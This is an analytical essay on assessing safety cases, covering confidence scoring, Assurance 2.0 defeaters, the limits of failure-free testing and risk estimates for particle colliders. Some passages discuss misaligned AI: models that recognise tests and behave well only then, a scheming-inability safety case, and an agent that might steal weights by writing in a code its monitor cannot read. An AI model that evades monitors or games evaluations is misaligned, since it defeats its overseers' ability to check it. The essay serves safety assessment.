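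To validate a technique, researchers would have to show that different people who apply it to the same argument get similar results, that two acceptable arguments about the same system get similar scores, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The last test is difficult even in older industries, because accidents are rare and companies keep their safety cases confidential. It is harder still for AI, which has few completed safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby say their method avoids a list of known counterexamples, but that is far from enough to validate it.

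An untested number can be worse than none if people trust it more than an equally unsupported verbal judgment. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger and cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers were seriously worried about how the rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that made too little allowance for unknowns. Verbal judgments can also mislead. Before the failed American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the decision to go ahead.

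### What the exercise is still good for

Defenders of these calculations mostly don't claim that the final number is accurate. Barrett and colleagues recommend using the numbers for comparisons, such as finding out which doubt matters most, as do Bloomfield and Rushby. In the seven-day example, one objection is that past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. Refuting it might raise the 0.6 for monitoring to 0.85, which would raise the total from 0.17 to 0.25. Another objection is that managers might resist a shutdown. Refuting that might raise the 0.8 for the shutdown evidence to 0.9, which would raise the total from 0.17 to 0.20. If both would take similar effort, the developer should look into monitoring first.

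This comparison is more reliable than the total. Under the product rule, refuting the monitoring objection multiplies the total by 0.85/0.6, or 1.42, and refuting the shutdown objection multiplies it by 0.9/0.8, or 1.13. The other five components affect both results equally, so the assessor could be badly wrong about all of them and still rank the two objections correctly.

Rough figures are enough for this purpose. In their original description of the method, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest entering 95% for high confidence, 5% for low confidence and 1% for a missing step, then seeing which changes move the result most. This can be useful early in a project, when the argument has many gaps and engineers have to decide which to fill.

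A more detailed model can reveal a weakness that the overall confidence figure hides. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby model the testing of a piece of software with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, which they say they plucked "from the air". The links represent how the specification, the software, the tests and the program that judges the test results depend on each other. After the software passes its tests, the model gives 99.5% confidence that it is correct, even though incorrect software would have a 33% chance of passing. Most of the confidence comes from the assumption that the software was probably correct to begin with.

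The main problem is the program that judges the test results. Bloomfield and Rushby then add a requirement that engineers find the specification easy to test against before testing begins. The chance that incorrect software passes drops by more than half, to 13%, while confidence in software that passes rises only from 99.5% to 99.85%. The confidence figure alone therefore makes the extra check look less useful than it is.

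Engineers can also find such weaknesses by thinking carefully, without any numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby show how an informal look at the same argument could suggest the same improvement. Assigning numbers mainly makes people consider how the claims depend on each other, which is easy to skip in a written argument. No study has compared the two approaches, so whether this benefit justifies the work remains a matter of opinion.

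For decisions that do need a number, Barrett and colleagues suggest putting it in the claim, for example that the yearly chance of more than $1 billion in damage is at most 1%. Engineers could then calculate the risk for the particular system, using data such as the measured failure rates of its safeguards, instead of applying a general rule for combining opinions. The reviewer would still need confidence in those calculations, and the developer would have to find evidence for the 1%.

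## Why very small risks are hard to demonstrate

To show that a disaster has less than a one-in-a-billion chance, a developer needs evidence that distinguishes that level of risk from, for example, one in a million. Testing can rarely provide this evidence, because a system at either level would pass almost any affordable test. A theoretical argument can yield an arbitrarily small figure, but the chance of a mistake in the argument is usually far larger than that figure. An assessor who is 95% confident in the result has still not determined the risk in the other 5% of cases.

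### What testing without failures can show

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability *p* every time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure probability that a clean record leaves reasonably open:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

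If a system completes n trials without failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, so 3,000 trials give a bound of about 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,602 as the number of failure-free uses needed for 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

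The rule applies to hours as well as uses. To demonstrate aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours, testers would need three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies of the system running day and night would take about 340 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. This differs from the probability that the system meets the bound, which also depends on the assessor's prior. Suppose the system is either practically perfect or fails at a rate of exactly 3/*n*. An assessor who thought these equally likely would be 95% sure after a clean test that the system is practically perfect. One who started out 90% sure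 that it fails at the 3/*n* rate would still give that a 31% chance.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how much confidence failure-free operation can justify in software on which lives depend. An observer who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failure should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). By this formula, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failure.

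Other evidence is of limited help. If a company's development method has produced ten highly reliable programs out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of being highly reliable. Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini found that in one military-style command system, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

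*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the other paper, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. It showed that the benefit depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently, which nobody can test. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about 3 times in 100 million hours. But if some inputs are hard for every programmer, two versions might fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would believe the system to be over 300 times safer than it is. In a well-known experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would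 predict.

Neither paper denies that extremely reliable software exists. American telephone switches, for instance, reportedly met a target of three minutes of downtime a year. But it is hard to know that software is this reliable before years of use have confirmed it. Littlewood and Strigini criticised the aviation standard DO-178 for requiring a very low failure rate and then, since nobody could prove it, certifying software by a different and insufficient method. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that some people had since used similar arguments to defend the standard, reasoning that regulators can't be blamed for omitting an impossible proof. They also observed that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main limit had become doubts about the test equipment and whether it recognises every failure.

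### Why the rule is weaker for AI

AI developers can run millions of tests cheaply, but even that many can't rule out very small risks. A million conversations without a dangerous answer give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the rate of such answers. A service that handles a billion conversations a day could stay within that bound and still give 3,000 dangerous answers daily. That may be tolerable for bad medical advice that a doctor will catch, but not for working instructions for a biological weapon. For the worst harms, testers can't run trials of the disaster, so they have to look for behaviour that might lead to it.

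The bound also depends on the tests being a fair sample of later use. Suppose a model gives dangerous help only with an unusual kind of request, and then only 1 time in 1,000. Only 1 in 100,000 test prompts is of this kind, but after release people discover the weakness, and such requests rise to 1 in 100. A million test prompts would have a 99% chance of producing no failures. The tester would then report an upper bound of 3 in a million, but the failure rate in use would be 10 in a million.

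Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. For machine-learning components such as those in self-driving cars, *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate failure probability for each kind of situation and weighting these by how often each occurs. This corrects for known differences between tests and use, such as more rain on the road than on the test track, but not for situations that nobody listed.

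Attackers make the problem worse because they search for inputs that cause failures, whereas the rule assumes that inputs arrive at random. A misaligned model that could recognise a test might also behave well during it. Its clean record would then be the same as an aligned model's, so it would not be evidence of alignment, however many trials it contained.

Developers also have to recognise a failure when it happens, which is harder for a long answer about chemistry than for a stalled engine. If the person or program grading the answers catches only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. A test record also applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, so only another long run without failures can restore confidence. The same problem applies to retraining a model, which changes far more than a typical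 repair does.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A developer who can't test for a very small risk may try to calculate it instead. The calculation gives the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is right*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the total risk in two: the risk if the argument is right times the chance that it is right, plus the risk if it is flawed times the chance that it is flawed. If *f* is the chance of a flaw, *r* the risk if the argument is right and *s* the risk if it is flawed, then

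$$\text{total risk} = r\,(1-f) + s\,f$$

The forecaster's overall chance of rain, in the first section, was the same kind of sum. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The total is

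$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report's author refined the calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

An unknown flaw in a risk estimate could mean that the true risk is higher or lower than reported. A moderate estimate, such as 30%, could be far off in either direction. But if the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher.

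Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields to judge how often arguments fail. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

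Such figures are only loosely relevant. A rounding error rarely overturns a paper's conclusion, and risk analysts have more time to check their calculations than nurses on a ward do. But retractions count only flaws that someone noticed and considered serious. For a long argument about an unfamiliar technology, an estimated 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw seems more likely to be too low than too high.

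Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, of modelling and of theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, made a modelling error. They left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The physicist Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within. Rechecking the arithmetic would have caught only the first of these mistakes.

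Rearranging the formula shows what a strict risk limit requires. The sample AI safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of 1 in 10 million a year. If the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, the developer needs a reason to think the yearly risk would stay below 1 in 10,000 even with the flaw.

#### The safety reports on particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tried their method on two machines that some people feared might destroy the Earth. At the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York, the main worry was a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert all ordinary matter it touched into strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and that the Moon and the stars have survived them. An influential analysis used this fact to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

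That analysis has around 30 steps. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the analysis has a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which is more than a million times the risk it calculated. It did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. People can only ever observe a planet that has survived, so they would find the Earth intact even in a universe where such disasters are common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year, so the original conclusion still held.

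The worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, was that it might make black holes. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017) traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, replied in a 2003 report that any black hole would evaporate at once, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned that claim. CERN then commissioned another study, published in 2008. Johnson adds that all five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division, and that one of CERN's leading physicists later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion".

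Ord and colleagues thought the 2008 study was much better constructed than its predecessors because it gave three lines of reasoning. It first argued that black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced any dangerous ones. If that is wrong too, the long lives of certain dense stars show that black holes either grow too slowly to matter or don't form.

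They still did not think the study settled whether the collider was safe. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in return for the collider's discoveries. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the study had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of destruction if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low.

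Much depends on how likely a disaster is if the safety argument is flawed. Someone who finds it wildly implausible that a collider could destroy the planet, regardless of the safety reports, might put that probability at one in a billion, so the possibility of a flaw adds a negligible amount to the total risk. This estimate may well be reasonable for colliders, but it rests on general background knowledge and very little on the safety report. A low figure is harder to defend for a highly capable AI system. An assessor might think a serious accident 5% likely if the argument that the system's safeguards work is wrong. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw then adds 1 in 20,000 to the risk.

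### What 95% confidence guarantees

The same problem came up in the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software that shuts the reactor down was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in this figure. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, because a simpler backup system without software could also shut the reactor down. According to Bishop and colleagues, part of the reasoning seems to have been that people who were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000 could treat the more cautious claim of 1 in 1,000 as certain.

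Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out when this reasoning is justified. Suppose an expert has confidence *c* that the failure probability is at most *y*, and will say nothing more. In the worst case consistent with this statement, the failure probability is exactly *y* if the expert is right and 100% if the expert is wrong. So the overall chance of failure is at most

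$$c \times y + (1-c) \times 1 = (1-c) + c\,y$$

This is the formula from *Probing the Improbable*, assuming that disaster is certain if the argument is flawed. With 95% confidence in the argument, the bound can't fall below 5%, even if *y* is zero. A standard that demands 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a billion therefore still allows, in the worst case, a 5% chance of disaster.

An expert who claims that a risk is 1 in 10,000 would need 99.91% confidence in that claim to justify treating a risk of 1 in 1,000 as certain. To guarantee a risk of 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence in a claim that the risk is even lower. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would state such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

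Doubt can also matter a good deal in less extreme cases. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 safety experts to assess a hypothetical protection system. Three thought it very unreliable. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, but the average of the failure rates they considered possible, weighted by likelihood, was about 1 in 100. The average was this high because they gave the remaining 10% of probability to much higher failure rates.

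#### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The bound is far too pessimistic for any system with a record of success, because a system that fails every time would have failed on its first use. It is also too pessimistic if the expert can limit how wrong the estimate might be. If *y* is 1 in 10,000 and the true value is certainly no more than 100 times higher, 95% confidence in the estimate keeps the overall risk to about 1 in 1,700 instead of 1 in 20. But the expert needs separate evidence for that limit.

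*Conservative Bayesian inference* draws conclusions from a successful test record and one or two beliefs that an expert can defend. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Experts seldom have one, and inventing one adds assumptions that can dominate the answer when there are few or no failures. The conservative method instead updates every prior that fits the expert's beliefs on the test results and reports the worst answer.

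After *n* uses without failure, the worst remaining possibility is a failure rate of roughly 1/*n*, which is low enough to have escaped notice and high enough to do damage. For a confident expert and a moderate number of uses, the worst-case risk is then close to

$$y + \frac{0.37\,(1-c)}{n}$$

Bishop and colleagues calculated exact values for an expert who starts with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. They also considered an expert who thinks the program may have no faults at all:

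| Uses without failure | Worst-case risk | If the expert gave a 50% chance of no faults | If the expert gave a 90% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.23% | 0.20% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 0.069% | 0.042% | 0.021% |
| 1,000 | 0.052% | 0.019% | 0.003% |

Ten successes cut the worst case by a factor of more than 20. But in the second column, no number of successes brings it below 0.05%, because the expert never ruled out a failure rate of exactly that size. This limit disappears if the expert believes the program might be perfect. An engineer might defend that belief for a short program with a mathematical proof of correctness, but hardly for a large neural network.

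The method can also reduce the testing needed. Zhao and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars. Under their theorem, an assessor who is already 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than required can reach 95% confidence that it meets the requirement after about a quarter of the failure-free driving needed under the 3/*n* rule. With a prior confidence of 50%, the two methods require about the same amount of driving, and with 10% the conservative method requires over 70% more. For a limit of one death in 10 billion miles, a quarter is still 7.5 billion miles, and Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads when the paper appeared.

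An assessor can't use one cautious prior for every question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst prior for predicting whether the next 100 uses will succeed differs from the worst prior for judging whether the failure rate is below a limit, so a prior that is cautious for one question can be optimistic for the other. They also cite results showing that small departures from independence between uses can change the conclusions considerably. AI failures are often far from independent, since a trick that works on a model once tends to work again and to spread.

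### Ways round the limits

In Ord and colleagues' example, a second, independent argument of the same quality would cut the contribution from flawed arguments from one in a million to one in a billion. However, showing that two arguments are independent is as hard as showing that competing versions of a program are. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and having a team of critics argue that the danger is real.

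Developers can also learn from cautious use. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving a system a modest provisional rating and raising it after a period of operation. The risk analysis would allow for the greater danger in the early period. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add that accepting a looser requirement at first is a political decision about acceptable risk, and that people should treat it as one instead of stretching the technical evidence to justify it.

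For AI, this could mean releasing a model to a few users, monitoring it closely and being ready to withdraw it. But a record of failure-free use justifies confidence only about a similar amount of further use. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior opinion, a system with 10,000 clean uses has only a 10% chance of reaching 100,000 without a failure. A developer who expands use tenfold at each stage should therefore expect failures along the way. The approach works if the developer notices them early and can undo the damage, but not when the harm is irreversible, as with a released pathogen or stolen model weights.

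The remaining option is to limit the harm a failure can do, so that nobody has to demonstrate a tiny failure rate. British nuclear guidance at the time of the 1993 paper did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If they needed a lower failure rate, they had to add separate protection, as at Sizewell B. Similarly, suppose an AI purchasing agent can spend at most $1,000 per task. If testing shows that it makes a ruinous purchase in at most 3 in a million tasks, the expected loss is at most 0.3 cents per task. Engineers then have to show that the agent can't get round the spending limit, which is usually easier because the limit can be a short conventional program that they can check line by line.

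### How improbable a disaster must be before people can ignore it

Even when nobody can demonstrate that a risk is tiny, people have to decide which unproven dangers deserve attention. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He mainly criticizes a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of extinction from AI as fearmongering. He thinks people need to be extremely sure they are right to dismiss such a concern, but not to ask for it to be investigated.

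Price compares the case with the space shuttle Challenger, which had seven people on board. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For a danger to the whole species, he suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk of about 1 in 10 million, the rate of serious accidents per flight in commercial aviation.

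A very strict limit on risk might forbid almost anything, because anyone can imagine a way for a new technology, or even an everyday act like dropping a pencil, to end the world, and nobody can prove that the chance is zero. In the extreme version of this problem, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems to justify paying.

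Investigating a risk costs far less than banning its source. Suppose an inquiry costs $10 million and would remove a tenth of whatever risk exists, and that eight billion lives are valued at $1 million each. The inquiry is then worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 80 million. Giving up a technology worth $100 trillion to avoid the same danger would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 1 in 80. Including future generations would lower both thresholds, but the threshold for the inquiry would still be a million times lower. Price's principle, as he states it, is about taking risks seriously, and people who followed it would go on to permit most of the things they investigated.

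That doesn't answer the mugger's argument, since the mugger can always threaten something bigger. Price replies that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of whoever gives the warning, and that experts give probabilities for an AI disaster that are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues answer the pencil example by noting that no known mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so dropping one seems no more likely to cause it than not dropping one, and the two chances cancel. For AI, experts can describe mechanisms in some detail. Holding back has risks too, since a safe system might help prevent a pandemic, but there is no reason to expect the risks of going ahead and of holding back to cancel exactly, so someone has to estimate both.

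## Soundness as a yes-or-no verdict and as a matter of degree

An assessor can report a safety argument as sound or unsound, or can grade it, for example at 90% confidence. The two methods can lead to different decisions about the same argument, especially if it is strong except for one unresolved doubt.

### The verdict in Assurance 2.0

In Assurance 2.0, assessors first decide whether an argument is sound, and they estimate probabilities only for arguments that pass. Its inventors, Bloomfield and Rushby, suspect that many older scoring techniques gave implausible results because engineers used one number both to decide whether an argument was sound and to measure its strength.

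Under the indefeasibility standard, an argument passes only if "no credible new information would change the assessment". *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes this standard from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. The standard also gives developers and reviewers a point at which to stop work.

In the method, each claim counts as true, false or unsupported. A claim becomes unsupported as soon as someone attaches a doubt to it, even if nobody has investigated the doubt. Because a claim needs all of its sub-claims, every claim above the doubted one also becomes unsupported, up to the top-level claim. These higher claims don't become false, because a bad argument for a conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

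*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) uses an everyday example. Jon, who is too young to drive, has to convince his father that Tim, a college student, is a safe driver who can take Jon to a football game. One sub-claim is that Tim has never had an accident, but a testimonial praising his driving mentions a minor incident missing from the official records.

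Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, "Tim has had no accidents" is now unsupported, and so is "Tim is a safe driver". If Jon finds out that a van hit Tim's parked car, that refutes the defeater and restores both claims, and Jon can keep the explanation on file in case his mother has the same worry. If Tim instead reversed into a post, Jon has to change the argument, perhaps by claiming only that Tim has had no accident above walking pace and showing that this is enough. Or his father can decide that the post doesn't matter and accept it as a residual doubt.

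Bloomfield and Rushby limit which doubts people may accept in this way. The developer has to consider how likely it is that accepting a doubt is a mistake, and how bad the consequences could be. If the resulting risk is above a threshold for concern, the doubt is "significant" and the developer can't accept it. A "minor" doubt is below the threshold but might exceed it together with others like it, so someone has to show that the whole group is "manageable". "Negligible" doubts don't matter even in large numbers. The yes-or-no verdict therefore depends on several judgments of degree that assessors make lower down in the argument.

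*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies this order of work to a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. DeepMind had itself found defeaters that it called important, but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that nobody can accept the residual risks of a safety case whose defeaters are still unmitigated. They didn't assess confidence, because nobody had yet shown that the argument was sound.

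### Ways of grading an argument

The most direct way to grade an argument's soundness is by the probability that its top-level claim is true, which assessors can calculate using the rules for combining claims described earlier. Barrett and colleagues think this probability is needed because safety cases usually end in a plain statement, such as that a system poses no unacceptable risk, and the decision-maker can't tell how confident anyone is in it.

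A simpler way to grade an argument is to count its defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes the version that John Goodenough and colleagues proposed, written *x*|*y*, where the developer has resolved *x* of the *y* defeaters that people have found. It is called a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon, who suggested in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Despite the name, it isn't a probability. A score of 19|20 doesn't mean the argument has a 95% chance of being right, because the unresolved defeater might be trivial or fatal.

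People also disagree about whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence in an argument. On one view, refuting an objection only restores the confidence people had in the argument before the objection. On the other, an argument that has survived 50 serious objections deserves more trust than one that nobody has challenged. The second view seems right if the critics tried hard to find a flaw, but then the quality of their search matters more than the number of objections.

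Verbal ratings such as "high" and "low" avoid false precision, and AI developers use them too. Anthropic, for example, has rated some risks from its models "very low" or "low". But these ratings are hard to combine. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that if an argument depends on 15 to 25 claims that each have "high" confidence, confidence in the whole argument might be only "medium". If "high" means a 97% chance of being true, the chance that 20 independent claims are all true is 54%. An assessor who reads 20 "high" ratings in a row could easily miss this.

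The assurance levels described earlier for aircraft software are a different kind of grade, because they set how much evidence a developer must produce. At the three strictest levels, for example, developers must write both high-level and detailed requirements, while at Level D they need only the high-level ones. At each level, though, the result is still a yes or a no, depending on whether the developer meets that level's standard.

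### What practitioners do

Engineers who write safety cases rarely put numbers on their confidence. The earlier finding that 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantitative methods negatively comes from interviews by Diemert and colleagues. They invited 29 people from their own professional networks and interviewed 19, who had worked on safety cases in industries such as cars, defence, rail and nuclear power. The 19 had an average of 16 years of experience in assurance. Two analysts independently labelled each passage of the transcripts by topic. They agreed on 57% of the detailed labels at first and on 97% after discussing their differences.

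All 19 practitioners relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists, but only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system. One recalled a product whose earlier releases already had safety cases. When the team first looked for doubts, it found about 25 new problems, around 12 of which had no easy fix. Others found defeaters useful but didn't know when to stop looking for them. Bloomfield and Rushby's stopping rule doesn't settle this in practice, because a team that can't think of any more serious doubts can't easily tell whether some remain.

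Ten of the 19 thought numerical results were hard to interpret. For example, it may be unclear whether a result of 0.82 is enough to deploy a system, or whether 0.87 would be enough after further work. Thirteen mentioned the extra work that assessing confidence would take. A large industrial safety case can have about 500 parts, and one of the newer numerical methods needs three or four inputs for each, for a total of 1,500 to 2,000 separate judgments.

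Only six of the practitioners had used an assessment of confidence to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 had used one to communicate with managers or other interested people. The sample was small and came from the researchers' contacts, so these shares may not hold for the whole profession. Still, practitioners often seem to use both verdicts and grades to inform discussion, and the final decision may depend on other things.

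### Several imperfect checks instead of one strong argument

Some AI researchers doubt that anyone will be able to produce a high-confidence safety argument in time. Samuel Bowman of Anthropic takes this view in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), which is about early systems that match human experts in at least some important fields. He expects that developers will not understand alignment well enough to predict whether a particular training run will produce an aligned model. He therefore argues that they should concentrate on catching and fixing failures, as bumpers on a bowling lane keep the ball out of the gutters.

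The developer trains a model and audits it in several ways at once, for example by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model. Bowman thinks that no single check would be reliable enough but that half a dozen good ones should catch any dangerous misalignment in systems of this kind.

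He admits that this largely means giving up on principled arguments that would justify high confidence. He leaves open how much confidence a developer should demand, rather than proposing a lower standard, and argues that building and testing checks is the easier way to reach most achievable levels of confidence.

A clean result at the end of the loop is hard to interpret, partly because its meaning depends on how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose the checks never flag an aligned model and together miss 1% of misaligned ones. By the formula given earlier for a clean test result, a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being misaligned if 90% of training attempts produce an aligned model, but about a 50% chance if only 1% of attempts do. A developer whose first model passes has some reason to think that its training usually works, but a developer whose eleventh model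 passes after ten failures has much less reason to think so, unless it understood and fixed the cause. Retraining until the warnings stop may also select for models that can evade those checks. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, while one with only two or three checks could run into trouble after a handful of repetitions.

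To test the checks, he would have researchers who know all of them build a deliberately misaligned model that tries to get past them. If the model gets past, the checks need improvement. If it doesn't, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

An assessor using Assurance 2.0 would probably reject a safety argument based on these checks alone. Nobody has refuted the known doubt that a model could evade all of them, and the consequences could be too serious to accept this as a residual doubt. The same assessor might still assign quite a high probability to the model being aligned.

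### One argument reported both ways

A hypothetical AI company wants to let a coding agent work on its internal servers. The company claims that the chance of the agent stealing the model's weights is at most 1 in 10,000 a year, mainly because a monitoring program reads everything the agent writes. Reviewers raise 20 defeaters, and the company refutes 19. The remaining defeater is that the agent might write in a code the monitor can't read, a possibility nobody has tested.

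Assessors think there is a 90% chance that the monitor could read such a code. They would be 97% confident in the company's claim if it could, and 30% confident if it could not. Their overall confidence is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 90%. Under Assurance 2.0, the claim is unsupported. A graded verdict could be 90%, 19|20 or "high".

The chief executive learns from the verdict that the argument is unfinished and which doubt must be resolved, but not whether resolving it is worth a two-week delay. The probabilities help her decide. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 1 in 10,000 if the claim is true and 1 in 100 if it is false. The overall chance is then roughly 1 in 900, and about two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the monitor can't read the code. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, testing the monitor and repairing it if necessary would reduce expected losses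 by about $7 million a year, so she would order the test if the delay cost $2 million but not if it cost $20 million. That may be the right choice for the company but not for everyone else, since whoever ends up with the weights could use them to harm people outside it.

A plain rule against open defeaters is attractive to a regulator, which has to treat companies alike and defend its decisions. If the regulator used grades instead, it would still have to turn them into a yes or no. The agent would fail if the regulator required 95% confidence and pass if it required 85%, so the company would have a reason to argue about the percentage. In slides on confidence in software, Bloomfield (2024) warned against "positional bargaining", in which each side defends a figure and loses sight of the reasons for it. Grades are still useful for deciding where to send inspectors, which is how British nuclear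 regulators use their middle band of tolerable risk.

Someone tracking progress learns little from a yes-or-no verdict until it changes. If confidence in arguments for this kind of agent rises from 60% to 75% to 90% over three years, a regulator that demands 95% will reject them every year. The percentages show the improvement, as long as the assessors haven't become more lenient. Counting refuted defeaters is a less suitable way to track progress. If better reviewers raise ten more defeaters and the company refutes five of them, the count goes from 19 of 20 refuted to 24 of 30, which looks like a decline even though people now understand the system better.

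### How verdicts and grades can mislead

With a yes-or-no verdict, a company that has one doubt left to settle gets the same result as one that has hardly started. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that soundness "lacks graduation". If a developer tests software less thoroughly and the assessor lowers the threshold for evidence to match, the argument can stay sound even though people have less reason to believe it.

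A fixed line also rewards developers for arguing that their safety case crosses it. The company with the coding agent could change the verdict most easily by calling the last defeater a residual doubt, on the grounds that agents are unlikely to write in code. The threshold for concern is a matter of judgment, and the company usually makes that judgment first. As a partial remedy, the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case suggest that reviewers estimate the residual risk themselves before reading the developer's estimate. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording how serious each defeater is and why someone dismissed it, so that others can check the reasoning later.

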